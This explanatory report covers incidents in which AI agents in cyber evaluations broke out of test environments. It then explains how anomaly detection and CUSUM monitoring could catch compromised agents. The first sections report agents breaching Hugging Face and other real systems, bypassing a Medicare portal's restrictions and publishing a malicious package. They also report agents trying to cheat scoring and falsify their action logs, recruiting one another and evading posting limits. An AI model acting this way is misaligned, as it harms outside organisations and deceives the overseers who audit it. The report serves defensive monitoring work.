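The remaining monitoring produced several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a security tool flagged activity on the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym. They also found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

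The server failed on 4 July under the volume of the agents' activity. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaws it had found. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

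On 11 July the agents extracted internal data from Hugging Face's live systems. About eleven and a half hours later, they ran their own commands there. Less than 13 hours after that, they had administrator-level access to several of its server clusters.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a language model that sorts its security alerts had connected several signals. The agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the delay was at most five days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

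When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, neither company knew whose agents had broken in. OpenAI began to find out after an alert on 19 July, when agents had attacked its own infrastructure. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn that its agents were responsible.

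OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that the automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case it tested. Both claims are plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans in their reasoning. But OpenAI made these assessments after it knew what to look for, and on 27 June it let the test continue even though staff had correctly traced an alarm to it.

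Some of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat, but no outside attacker had turned the agents against OpenAI. Across many attempts, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. During training, agents had sometimes earned rewards for similar workarounds, which probably encouraged them to try more.

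METR's review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), provides a partial check on OpenAI's account. The investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their scoring program worked, whereas OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers. They focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's response, so the history of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI's own report.

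The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions because they wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they had reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. The two findings may concern different records, but either way, an operator who audits agents from their transcripts has good reason to compare those transcripts with records the agents cannot alter.

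Agents also drew each other into the attack. One became an organiser and handed out hundreds of assignments. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from it, directly or through others. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that models were more ready to accept harmful requests from peer agents than from users.

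### The Medicare statistics portal

About three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, another of OpenAI's internal agents entered an Australian government website without permission, and neither OpenAI nor the government noticed. As part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. When it could not get some of the data, it got around the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

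The Medicare web portal that an OpenAI agent hacked was an outdated system separate from Medicare's main records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The agent's task gave it a legitimate reason to visit the portal, so security depended on the agent stopping when it was refused access or on the old software blocking it.

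OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident, the company had begun searching its models' past activity for misconduct. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes a review of billions of evaluation and training runs.

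OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell the government. It attributed this to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its email arrived early on 10 September in an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

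It is less clear which monitoring covered this agent. Information Age describes it as lacking the typical safeguards of public models. OpenAI had focused its reasoning monitors on coding work, so they probably did not cover the agent, but the accounts of the case do not confirm this or explain why the government's own systems missed the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why those systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

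In October, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He credited this change with allowing OpenAI to notify the New South Wales government of another improper access within 48 hours. That would be a great improvement on 84 days, although it is unclear whether the 48 hours began with the access or with the alarm. Infobae reports that by November the Australian government had decided to require AI companies to report such incidents immediately.

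### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

The Hugging Face incident also prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six, the earliest in April, in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Staff began the review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day.

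Anthropic had trusted a test environment belonging to a partner, Irregular. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had switched off its usual classifiers and misuse monitoring to measure what the models could do, and nobody was monitoring the logs in real time. Anthropic acknowledges that live monitoring, or checking the connections before the tests, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

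In the most serious incident, Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. Claude used credentials from the scanner to get further into the security company's infrastructure.

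PyPI had acted quickly, but nobody connected the package with Anthropic's tests until the July review. By the time Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the activity.

The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped on its own, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic cautions against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, but they show that an agent's own judgement is a poor substitute for outside monitoring, especially when its operator has told it something false.

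### How long the compromises lasted

Detection delay is the time between the start of a compromise and the alarm. In the table, the delay starts at the first known harmful release or access. Where only the date of publication or response is known, the figure is an upper limit.

| Case | Start | Detection | Delay | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | March 2020 | December 2020 | About 8 months or more | An unfamiliar phone on a FireEye employee's account |
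| XZ Utils | 24 February 2024 | 29 March 2024 | 34 days | Slow logins |
| Salesloft Drift | 8 August 2025 | By 20 August 2025 | At most 12 days | Unclear |
| postmark-mcp | 17 September 2025 | By 25 September 2025 | At most 8 days | A scanner flagged changed behaviour |
| OpenAI's package server | 26 June 2026 | 27 June 2026 | About a day | Unusual network activity |
| Hugging Face notices the intrusion | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July 2026 | At most 5 days | A model connected several security signals |
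| OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days | Matching credentials |
| OpenAI finds the Medicare intrusion | 18 June 2026 | 11 August 2026 | 54 days | A review of past runs |
| Services Australia learns of it | 18 June 2026 | 11 September 2026 | 85 days | OpenAI's email |
| Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | 23 to 24 July 2026 | About 12 to 16 weeks | A review of past runs |

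The length of the delay depends on the starting date. For SolarWinds, it increases to about 15 months if measured from the first intrusion in September 2019. In the Drift case, the intruders had been in Salesloft's repositories for months before they stole customers' data.

OpenAI had an alert within about a day of the agents gaining administrator rights on its package server. This was the shortest delay in the table, but OpenAI left the server running for eight more days, so the incident was not the quickest to end. A faster detector would not have changed the decision to let the test continue.

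Outsiders discovered several of these compromises. FireEye found the one at SolarWinds, Freund found the back door in XZ Utils, and Koi exposed the email tool. In the Medicare case and Anthropic's tests, the AI developers themselves eventually found what the victims had missed. They were able to because they had kept their agents' transcripts, but nobody searched these for break-ins until weeks or months after they became available.

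An intruding agent can do a lot in a few days. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Some were preparatory steps on other companies' systems. That is an average of about 160 actions an hour, so a check every 30 minutes would have allowed about 80 actions between checks.

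### Whether lighter scrutiny was the cause

Reduced or missing scrutiny contributed to several of these cases, but for different reasons. In the two clearest examples, a good record made later harm easier. Jia Tan earned the power to publish releases through good work. The email tool gained users while it was harmless, and its next update could then reach anyone who accepted it without checking again.

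The Drift thefts depended on credentials that still worked after they were stolen. Narrower permissions or shorter-lived tokens would probably have limited the damage, whatever level of monitoring Drift's customers used. There is little sign that SolarWinds customers had relaxed their checks because of Orion's track record. They were relying on a signature that could not show whether the code had been altered before SolarWinds signed it.

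For the AI agents, the question is which kinds of monitoring remained when the developers removed their usual safeguards.

| Workload | What was missing | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym tests | Product classifiers, automatic review and reasoning monitors | Network and server alerts, and saved transcripts |
| OpenAI's evaluation involving Medicare | Typical safeguards of public models; live monitoring is unclear | Saved records that staff could review later |
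| Anthropic's cyber tests | Usual classifiers and misuse monitoring, and live monitoring of logs | Saved transcripts |

OpenAI and Anthropic removed safeguards from their cyber tests to measure what the models could do without them, not because the agents had behaved well. Both companies expected the test environments to contain any harm. Lower scrutiny contributed to both cases, but the failed boundary was just as important, and in OpenAI's case the failure to act on the alarms was too. The Medicare evidence does not establish how much difference live monitoring would have made.

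These failures also show a weakness in tiers based on consequence. A test in which an agent attacks imaginary companies can be considered low-risk only if its environment is sealed. Anthropic acknowledges that such tests may appear low-risk because nothing inside them is real. Once the agents could reach the internet, their tests belonged in a much higher tier, and neither company's checks got them reclassified in time.

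None of the seven cases directly tests the promotion schemes that AWS and the Cloud Security Alliance propose. No operator in these cases gave an AI agent more power and less monitoring because of its record and then saw the agent cause harm. XZ Utils comes closest, but the trusted party was a person, or perhaps several people using one name.

### The compromises nobody has found

The table gives delays only for compromises that somebody discovered. It omits any back door that nobody has noticed, however long it has been in place, so the true average delay is probably longer than the published cases suggest.

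The discoveries of the three agent cases were also linked. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face case because of an alert on 19 July about a separate attack on its own servers. That finding led OpenAI and Anthropic to search their old records, and they found the Medicare intrusion and the misconfigured tests. Without the alert, all three cases might have stayed unexplained for much longer.

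Later reports suggest that these searches missed things or that companies did not disclose everything they knew. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents targeted a wiki, only after Reuters had written about it. Unnamed employees said that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

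Six groups of outside investigators then found that agents had used more than 10 other undisclosed websites to communicate, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. The agents had evaded a restriction on posting to the web, though this did not amount to hacking. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misconduct across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically.

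There is also no count of the trusted components that stayed sound. Seven compromises among 100 trusted programs and agents would be far more alarming than seven among 100 million. Anthropic's review is unusual in reporting a total, with six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But that figure counts only the break-ins that reviewers found, and every agent in those tests ran with reduced safeguards. Measuring the effect of that reduction would also require the rate among similar agents that kept their safeguards.

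## Detecting a change in a trusted agent's behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic kept records of their agents' break-ins, but nobody searched some of those records for weeks or months. A program that examines records as they arrive could raise an alarm much sooner, if it can tell normal work from abnormal work. Research on such programs began around 1980 with a report by James Anderson, who had earlier proposed the reference monitor.

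### Denning's model

Dorothy Denning set out the classic design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She reasoned that someone who breaks into a system will use it abnormally, so a program that compares activity with a record of normal use can detect the break-in even if the weakness the intruder used is unknown. For example, a thief with an employee's password might log in at night or open far more files than the employee does.

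For each action, Denning's system records who acted, what they did and to what, any error, the resources used and the time. It condenses each user's records into a baseline, a statistical description of that user's normal behaviour. If a new record departs too far from the baseline, the system alerts a security officer.

This approach is called anomaly detection. The main alternative, signature detection, compares activity with a list of known attacks, as AWS does when it looks for known injection phrases. Axelsson explains in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that signatures can catch known attacks quickly but tend to miss new ones. Anomaly detection may catch new attacks and people who abuse their legitimate privileges. A hijacked refund agent has a valid key and permission to pay, so its behaviour may be the only visible sign that something is wrong.

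### What to record for an agent

Denning's six items suit an agent fairly well, but an agent also passes work to other agents, contacts outside services and changes whenever someone updates its model. The shop might record the following.

| What to record | Normal for the refund agent | A departure worth checking |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their order | Open letter, fetch account, compare order, pay | A payment without a comparison |
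| Data touched | One customer's account and orders | Hundreds of accounts in one session |
| Destinations | The shop's own systems and the card that paid | An unfamiliar server or bank account |
| Volume | About 40 refunds an hour by day | 90 refunds in an hour |
| Timing | Few refunds at night | A burst at 3 a.m. |
| Delegation | Cases arrive from the mail agent | An order from an agent that has never sent one |
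| Version | The approved model, prompt and tools | A change that nobody approved |

A change in where an agent sends data or money is easy to overlook. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which is about finding unauthorised agents on company computers, describes a test in which an agent and an ordinary program ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections. Only the remote service differed, so a detector that ignored it had to flag both or neither. Two refunds can likewise match in amount, timing and order of calls, and differ only in where the money goes.

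The most useful records also depend on what the agent can do. For agents that only read data, *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) recommends watching query patterns and the amount of data collected, with an alert at, say, 10,000 records in a session. For agents that change data, it recommends watching how often they make changes, how far the effects reach and whether staff can reverse them.

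Elastic's *The future of governing AI agents* argues for recording the agent's reasoning too, including the evidence it used and the alternatives it rejected. Elastic sells software for storing and searching such records. The reasoning would help a clerk understand an alarm, but the agent writes it and could falsify it, so it is safer to build the baseline from the gateway's log of calls.

### How to build a baseline

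The simplest baseline uses an average and a standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the average. The shop chooses something to measure, collects values from a period when it believes the agent was working properly, and sets limits at

average ± d × standard deviation

Suppose the agent issues an average of 40 refunds an hour during the day, with a standard deviation of 6. If d is 3, the limits are 22 and 58, so an hour with 90 refunds raises an alarm. Huang describes three standard deviations as typical and gives an example of an agent whose baseline comes from 90 days of normal operation.

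If the values follow a bell curve, about 0.27 per cent of normal ones fall outside these limits. But counts of an agent's actions often don't. Denning relied on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and says that at most 1/d² of values can lie more than d standard deviations from the average. For d = 3, that is up to 11 per cent. Before using the limits, the shop should therefore count how many alarms they would have raised on its past records.

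An average across all hours can hide a theft at night. If a thief has the agent issue 300 extra refunds over an eight-hour night, that adds about 38 an hour to the usual five. The total of 43 is well within the daytime limits. A separate night-time baseline, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, has an upper limit of 11, so the theft triggers an alarm in the first hour.

A baseline can also describe the sequence of calls. Denning's model included the probability of each event given the one before. If the refund agent has almost always checked the order before paying, a payment right after it opens a letter is very unlikely under the baseline, even if the amount is normal.

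A baseline that keeps updating can absorb slow drift in an agent's behaviour, so the drift may go unnoticed. The shop can reduce this risk by keeping a fixed copy of the original baseline and comparing the agent's behaviour with both baselines.

### A separate baseline for each task and version

A baseline is only useful if it describes the work the agent is doing now. If an agent issues refunds on most days and prepares a sales report once a month, reading 5,000 accounts is normal for the report but alarming during a refund. A single baseline for both jobs would have to be loose enough to allow the report, which would leave the refund work poorly protected.

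A new version of the agent makes both the old baseline and the old record less reliable. Elastic hopes to avoid starting again by writing down the agent's method separately from the model, so that the evidence applies to the method and staff need only check that the new model follows it. This could preserve some of the evidence about the quality of decisions, but it is much less useful for a baseline, because two models can follow the same written method with different numbers of calls, in a different order.

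*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) provides some evidence that monitors can transfer badly from one model to another. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to develop rules for detecting a decline in a model's performance, then applied the rules unchanged to two other models. For each model, they tested the rules on 18 conversations with a planned change and 12 without one.

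| Rule developed on GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative rule: changes detected within 33 turns | 6 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Baseline threshold rule: alarms when there was a change | 11 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Baseline threshold rule: alarms when there was none | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

The samples are small and come from conversations rather than agents at work, but the rules clearly failed on the new models. The same study found that performance could decline from the first turn as the conversation grew longer, which leaves no stable period to use as a baseline. If the refund agent handles a whole day's cases in one conversation, the shop should compare its hundredth case with the hundredth case on earlier days. The shop could also restart the agent for each customer.

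If the shop discarded the old baseline at every update, it would have no baseline just when a faulty update could do harm. Before releasing the new version, the shop could run it on saved letters to make a provisional baseline. The clerk could then check more of the agent's work until enough live records come in.

### Adding up weak evidence

Fixed limits apply to each hour or call separately, so they can miss a small change that lasts. *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (E. S. Page, 1954) addressed this problem in factory inspection with a method now known as CUSUM (cumulative sum), which keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed.

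Suppose 1 per cent of the refund agent's tool calls normally fall outside its baseline, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 5 per cent. After each call, the monitor calculates

S = max(0, previous S + log-likelihood ratio)

The log-likelihood ratio is the natural logarithm of how probable the call is after the change, divided by how probable it is before:

- For an unusual call, ln(0.05 / 0.01) = 1.61.
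- For a usual call, ln(0.95 / 0.99) = −0.041.

An unusual call therefore adds 1.61 to S, and a usual call subtracts 0.041. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold, here 9.2. A short run of calls might look like this.

| Calls | Change in S | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 usual | −0.04, but S cannot fall below 0 | 0 |
| 1 unusual | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 10 usual | −0.41 | 1.20 |
| 1 unusual | +1.61 | 2.81 |
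| 20 usual | −0.82 | 1.98 |
| 1 unusual | +1.61 | 3.59 |

About 39 usual calls cancel out one unusual call, but six unusual calls in a row add up to 9.66 and raise an alarm.

The total can't fall below zero because a long good record would otherwise delay the alarm. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), which applies CUSUM to radio signals, explains that a total far below zero would have to climb back before it could show a change. The same delay affects a trust score that stays high because of 2,000 past good actions. Under CUSUM, an agent that has worked well for a year gets no more credit than one that has worked well for a few days.

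### How long the alarm takes

After the change, S rises by an average of

0.05 × 1.61 − 0.95 × 0.041 ≈ 0.041

per call. Dividing the threshold of 9.2 by this figure gives an average detection delay of about 220 calls. If one refund takes four calls and the shop issues 1,000 refunds a day around the clock, that is about 80 minutes.

The shop sets the threshold according to how many false alarms it will accept. By a standard result, a CUSUM with threshold h will go at least eʰ observed actions between false alarms on average, if the agent's behaviour stays normal and the assumed probabilities are right. A threshold of ln(10,000), about 9.2, therefore guarantees an average gap of at least 10,000 calls, and the real gap is usually much longer. Guaranteeing a million calls needs a threshold of 13.8, which lengthens the detection delay by about half, to about 330 calls.

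The size of the change affects the delay much more. *Trivium* (2026) describes the delay as roughly the threshold divided by the separation between normal and changed behaviour, and notes that the guarantee covers only changes large enough to detect. The table applies this estimate to four monitors, each set to detect a different rise from 1 per cent, with the threshold at 9.2.

| Unusual calls rise to | Average delay if the monitor observes every call |
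|---|---|
| 2% | about 2,400 calls |
| 5% | about 220 calls |
| 10% | about 64 calls |
| 20% | about 21 calls |

The shop can run several of these monitors together at little cost, although each one adds some false alarms.

Some signs deserve more weight than others. Suppose one call in 10,000 normally sends money to a new bank account, and the shop thinks this would rise to one in ten if a thief took over. Each such call then adds ln(1,000), or 6.9, so the second one would raise an alarm. The shop can get the normal rate from the agent's records, but it has to guess the rate under a thief because it has probably never seen a takeover.

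A simpler version, described in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), avoids that guess. The monitor can keep a running total of how far each measurement exceeds the normal average plus a small allowance. With an average of 40 refunds an hour and an allowance of 6, an hour with 55 refunds adds 9 to the total. If the threshold is 30, four such hours in a row raise an alarm, even though each was below the fixed limit of 58.

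CUSUM is close to the best possible method when its assumptions hold. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that no detector can beat certain lower bounds on delay, and that CUSUM approaches these bounds as false alarms become rarer. In practice, the delay can be much longer than the minimum. For detecting when a language model begins to invent something, the paper calculates a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens (word fragments) at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Its learned version of CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases it caught, compared with 31 for a simpler detector.

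CUSUM can detect a lasting change in the agent, but it may not catch a single theft in time. One unusual payment of $5,000 may add only 1.61 to the total, and the money is gone by the time more evidence arrives. The shop therefore still needs prior approval or a firm limit for any payment it can't afford to lose.

### The cost of observing fewer actions

The 220 calls in this example include only those the monitor observes. If it observes a random 5 per cent of all calls, the evidence builds up 20 times more slowly, and the average delay rises to about 4,500 calls. For the shop, the alarm comes after more than a day instead of 80 minutes.

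Suppose each additional unusual call is a fraudulent refund of $45. These make up 4 per cent of the calls after the change.

| Calls observed | Average delay | Fraudulent refunds before the alarm | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 220 calls | about 9 | about $400 |
| 5% | 4,500 calls | about 180 | about $8,100 |

If a promotion also raises the payment limit from $50 to $500, and the fraudulent refunds grow to $450 each, the loss reaches about $81,000. Raising the limit multiplies the loss by 10 and sampling multiplies it by 20, so together they multiply it by 200. An operator who promotes agents under the AWS or Cloud Security Alliance design would therefore need to avoid making monitoring sparser at the same time.

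This comparison slightly overstates the delay caused by sampling, because a monitor that observes fewer calls also raises fewer false alarms per day. The shop could lower the threshold from 9.2 to 6.2 and keep the same guarantee for every 10,000 calls the agent makes. The delay would still be about 3,000 calls, nearly 14 times as long as with full observation.

*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) presents a version of CUSUM that skips some observations when recent evidence points towards normal behaviour, then resumes them. It performed significantly better than skipping observations at random. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reports that a related method could skip more than half of the observations before a change while adding less than 10 per cent to the delay in detecting it. That result is for measurements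 that follow a bell curve. An ordinary tool call is much weaker evidence that the agent is sound, so the refund shop could probably skip fewer observations.

The gateway already logs every call, and a CUSUM needs only a few sums per call, so the shop has little reason to sample at this stage. It can't afford to have a large model or a clerk read every case, so it could calculate S for every call and pay for a closer reading only when S passes, say, 3. OpenAI's activation probes save computing power in a similar way.

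### Why most alarms are false

The refund agent's monitoring program raised mostly false alarms because harmful refunds were rare. A more accurate monitor has the same problem when harm is rarer still. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and a monitor checks each one with the same error rates as auto mode's full classifier, wrongly flagging 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and missing 17 per cent of harmful ones.

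| Harmful actions a day | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 10 | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| 1 | about 1 | 400 | 0.2% |

With 100 harmful actions, the company has 483 alarms a day to investigate. At five minutes each, that takes about 40 hours of work, and five out of six alarms are false. With one harmful action, nearly every alarm is false.

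People tend to judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the thing it looks for is. Axelsson illustrated this base-rate fallacy with a small computer installation that produced a million records a day and had two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 per cent of its alarms would be true.

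He also worried that too many false alarms might lead security officers to ignore the true ones. Nobody had yet tested this in computer security, but research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false.

Reducing false positives helps much more than catching the last few harmful actions. If the monitor in the table caught every harmful action, the company with 100 of them would get 100 true alarms and 400 false ones. If it still missed 17 per cent but raised a tenth as many false alarms, the company would get 83 true alarms and 40 false ones.

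Another remedy is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, under which a defender doesn't act on every signal straight away. Suppose one session in 1,000 is compromised, and the monitor checks two actions in each session with the error rates above. The chance that a session is compromised is 17 per cent after one alarm and 98 per cent after two. If one session in 100,000 is compromised, the chance after two alarms is only 30 per cent.

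This calculation assumes the two errors are independent, which they often aren't. A customer who honestly returns 40 lamps at once may set off both alarms. Waiting also lets the first payment go through. The shop could reduce that loss by holding large payments after one alarm and stopping the agent only after more evidence, since briefly delaying a refund does little harm.

### Detectors built for language-model agents

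Researchers have begun to test detectors on agents, mostly with simulated work. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained several detectors to tell attacked sessions from harmless ones. The main data set, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, files, databases and web searches. It contains 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered a tool's inputs, outputs or both. A second set, ATBench, has about 1,000 hand-picked sessions with subtler attacks, including prompt injections and malicious tools.

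*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for agents that report success when they have failed. This kind of compromise involves no attacker, as when the refund agent tells a customer that a payment has gone through but never sent it. The tests used tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks.

| Detector | Test | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
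| Zavrak's XGBoost detector | RAS-Eval, tasks not used in training | 7% | 7% |
| Zavrak's XGBoost detector | ATBench | 36% | 27% |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | tau2-bench, with 10% of cases flagged | 28% | about 5% |

XGBoost, a standard method that combines many simple decision trees, outperformed Zavrak's more elaborate neural networks on RAS-Eval. In the tau2-bench test, the strongest language-model judge missed 87 per cent of false successes when it flagged the same share of cases, which is evidence against simply asking a model whether an agent did its job.

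None of these results is good enough for the shop to act on alarms automatically. If it handled 1,000 refund cases a day and one was attacked, even the first detector would raise about 70 false alarms for one true alarm. In RAS-Eval, 86 per cent of sessions were attacked, so nearly every alarm was bound to be true. In the tau2-bench test, where false success was fairly common, half the alarms were false. The researchers recommend their detector from that test only for sorting cases for people to review.

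Zavrak's experiments also show that a monitor can detect attacks better when it has access to the content of an agent's tool calls. He measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. A neural network given only the names of the tools, a code derived from their inputs and the length of their replies scored 64 per cent. The same kind of network scored 92 per cent when it was also given the content of the calls. Good monitoring may therefore require access to customers' letters and account details.

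He also found that the usual way of testing can inflate a detector's score. When the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, a detector without access to content scored 90 per cent, but it scored only 64 per cent on new tasks because it had mostly learned which tools went with which task. Published figures may be much too high if they come from tests that reuse training tasks, so a shop should test a detector on kinds of cases that it hasn't been trained on.

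Harmful actions can resemble normal work, so a detector may miss them. One of Zavrak's detectors caught 87 per cent of sessions when attackers had changed both a tool's inputs and its outputs, but 37 per cent when they had changed only the inputs. A firm rule that refunds may go only to the card that paid protects against a changed account number better than judging whether the number looks odd.

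The best figures may also be too high. All the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval came from one model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. The detectors judge a session only after it ends, which makes them a form of audit.

*TraceAegis* (2025) comes closer to Denning's idea. It learns the normal order of an agent's tool calls and what each call should mean in context, then flags departures from either. The researchers tested it on thousands of sessions from two kinds of agent. Zavrak reports an F1 score above 0.94, meaning it caught most of the abnormal sessions and raised few false alarms. It needed labelled examples for each kind of work. Zavrak cites another detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic records, that wrongly flagged two-thirds of harmless data.

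Many of these tests are too small to establish the low false-positive rates that real work requires. *AgentShield* (2026), which uses traps to detect compromised agents, was tested for false alarms on 97 harmless tasks, each repeated five times. Even with no false alarms in those 485 runs, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of about 0.6 per cent, or 600 false alarms in 100,000 runs. The true uncertainty is greater because the runs repeat the same tasks.

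The best example from real work is a system called Agentic Detection and Response, which Elastic reports Uber has installed on more than 7,000 machines. It collects agents' prompts and reasoning as well as the file changes and service calls that security teams normally watch. This shows that a large company can gather such records, but Elastic's account includes no error rates, so it is unclear how many compromises the system catches. Elastic also has an interest in the example, since Uber stores the records in Elastic's software.

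### Sommer and Paxson's objection

*Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, contains the best-known argument against learned anomaly detection. Researchers had published many such detectors for computer networks, but few organisations used them in daily operation. Sommer and Paxson attributed this partly to the task itself.

They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector typically learns only from normal activity and has to treat whatever doesn't fit as suspicious. Network traffic varies so much from day to day that much harmless activity doesn't fit. Staff must investigate every false alarm, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Researchers also had little realistic data for testing their systems.

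Sommer and Paxson described a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what an operator needs to know. The detector can report that the refund agent issued 90 refunds in an hour, but the manager needs to know whether a thief has taken over the agent or the shop has sent out a batch of broken lamps.

Sommer and Paxson recommended using machine learning more narrowly. They advised researchers to decide exactly which attacks a detector should find, limit its task accordingly, and understand why it succeeds or fails. The refund agent is a promising case for this approach because it has few tools, does the same job all day and should pay only cards that customers have used. The activity of a research agent that visits new websites and writes new programs every hour is closer to the varied network traffic that worried them.

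Detectors like Zavrak's address the point about examples by learning from attacks as well as harmless work. This makes the task more like spam filtering, but such detectors may do badly on attacks unlike those they have seen, and catching unfamiliar attacks is part of the promise of anomaly detection. Zavrak trained a separate detector for each test, yet accuracy was still lower on ATBench than on RAS-Eval, which shows how much results depend on the test.

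Language models may narrow the semantic gap by explaining alarms. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that models' explanations were fairly accurate when they had correctly identified an attack. But the models also flagged many harmless events, apparently because they reacted strongly to odd names and high volumes of activity. A model could help the clerk interpret an alarm about 90 refunds in an hour, as long as the shop doesn't treat its output as proof.

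*Detecting Shadow AI* suggests checking whether anyone authorised a tool rather than judging its behaviour, because an agent's actions are usually what its user asked for. A company can check authorisation against its policies. The shop can do the same for delegation by checking whether the agent that ordered a payment had the authority to do so. An alarm of this kind shows which rule was broken, but the method covers only rules that someone has thought to write.

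The complaint about realistic data still applies. A shop can reduce its uncertainty about one of these detectors by running it for a month without letting it block anything, while the clerk checks its alarms and a random sample of the cases it passed. The alarms would show how much work the detector creates, and the sample would reveal common failures, though probably not rare ones.

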